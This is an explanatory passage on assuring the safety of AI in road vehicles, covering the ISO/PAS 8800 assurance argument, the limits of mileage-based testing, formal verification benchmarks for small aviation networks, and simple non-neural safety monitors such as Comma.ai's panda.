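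ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument, meaning an evidence-based case that the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing, system design and monitoring during operation can contribute evidence. The specification does not appear to require formal proof of a whole perception network.

Testing also has limits, because a company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a serious failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures occur less than once per 100 million miles. A new version of the network could invalidate much of that evidence. Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees "essential for certification and reliability" in safety-critical applications, although their report is mainly about the network, not the system around it.

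Aviation offers an example of a more limited use. The aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace proposed another benchmark, with networks of 60,000 to 262,000 parameters that predict how long a component will last. The company says that safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance verification methods to gain approval. The benchmark's properties are easy to state. For example, the predicted lifetime must stay within a given range when the sensor readings stay within theirs. Seven tools settled all 62 instances in 2026.

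A safety monitor in a car could be equally small if its task were as simple. Comma.ai's panda limits steering without a neural network, but it can't detect whether the road ahead is clear. A monitor that checks this needs its own perception system, which could be a verified obstacle detector without a neural network. However, detecting an obstacle is a much narrower task than reading a traffic light or recognising that a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.
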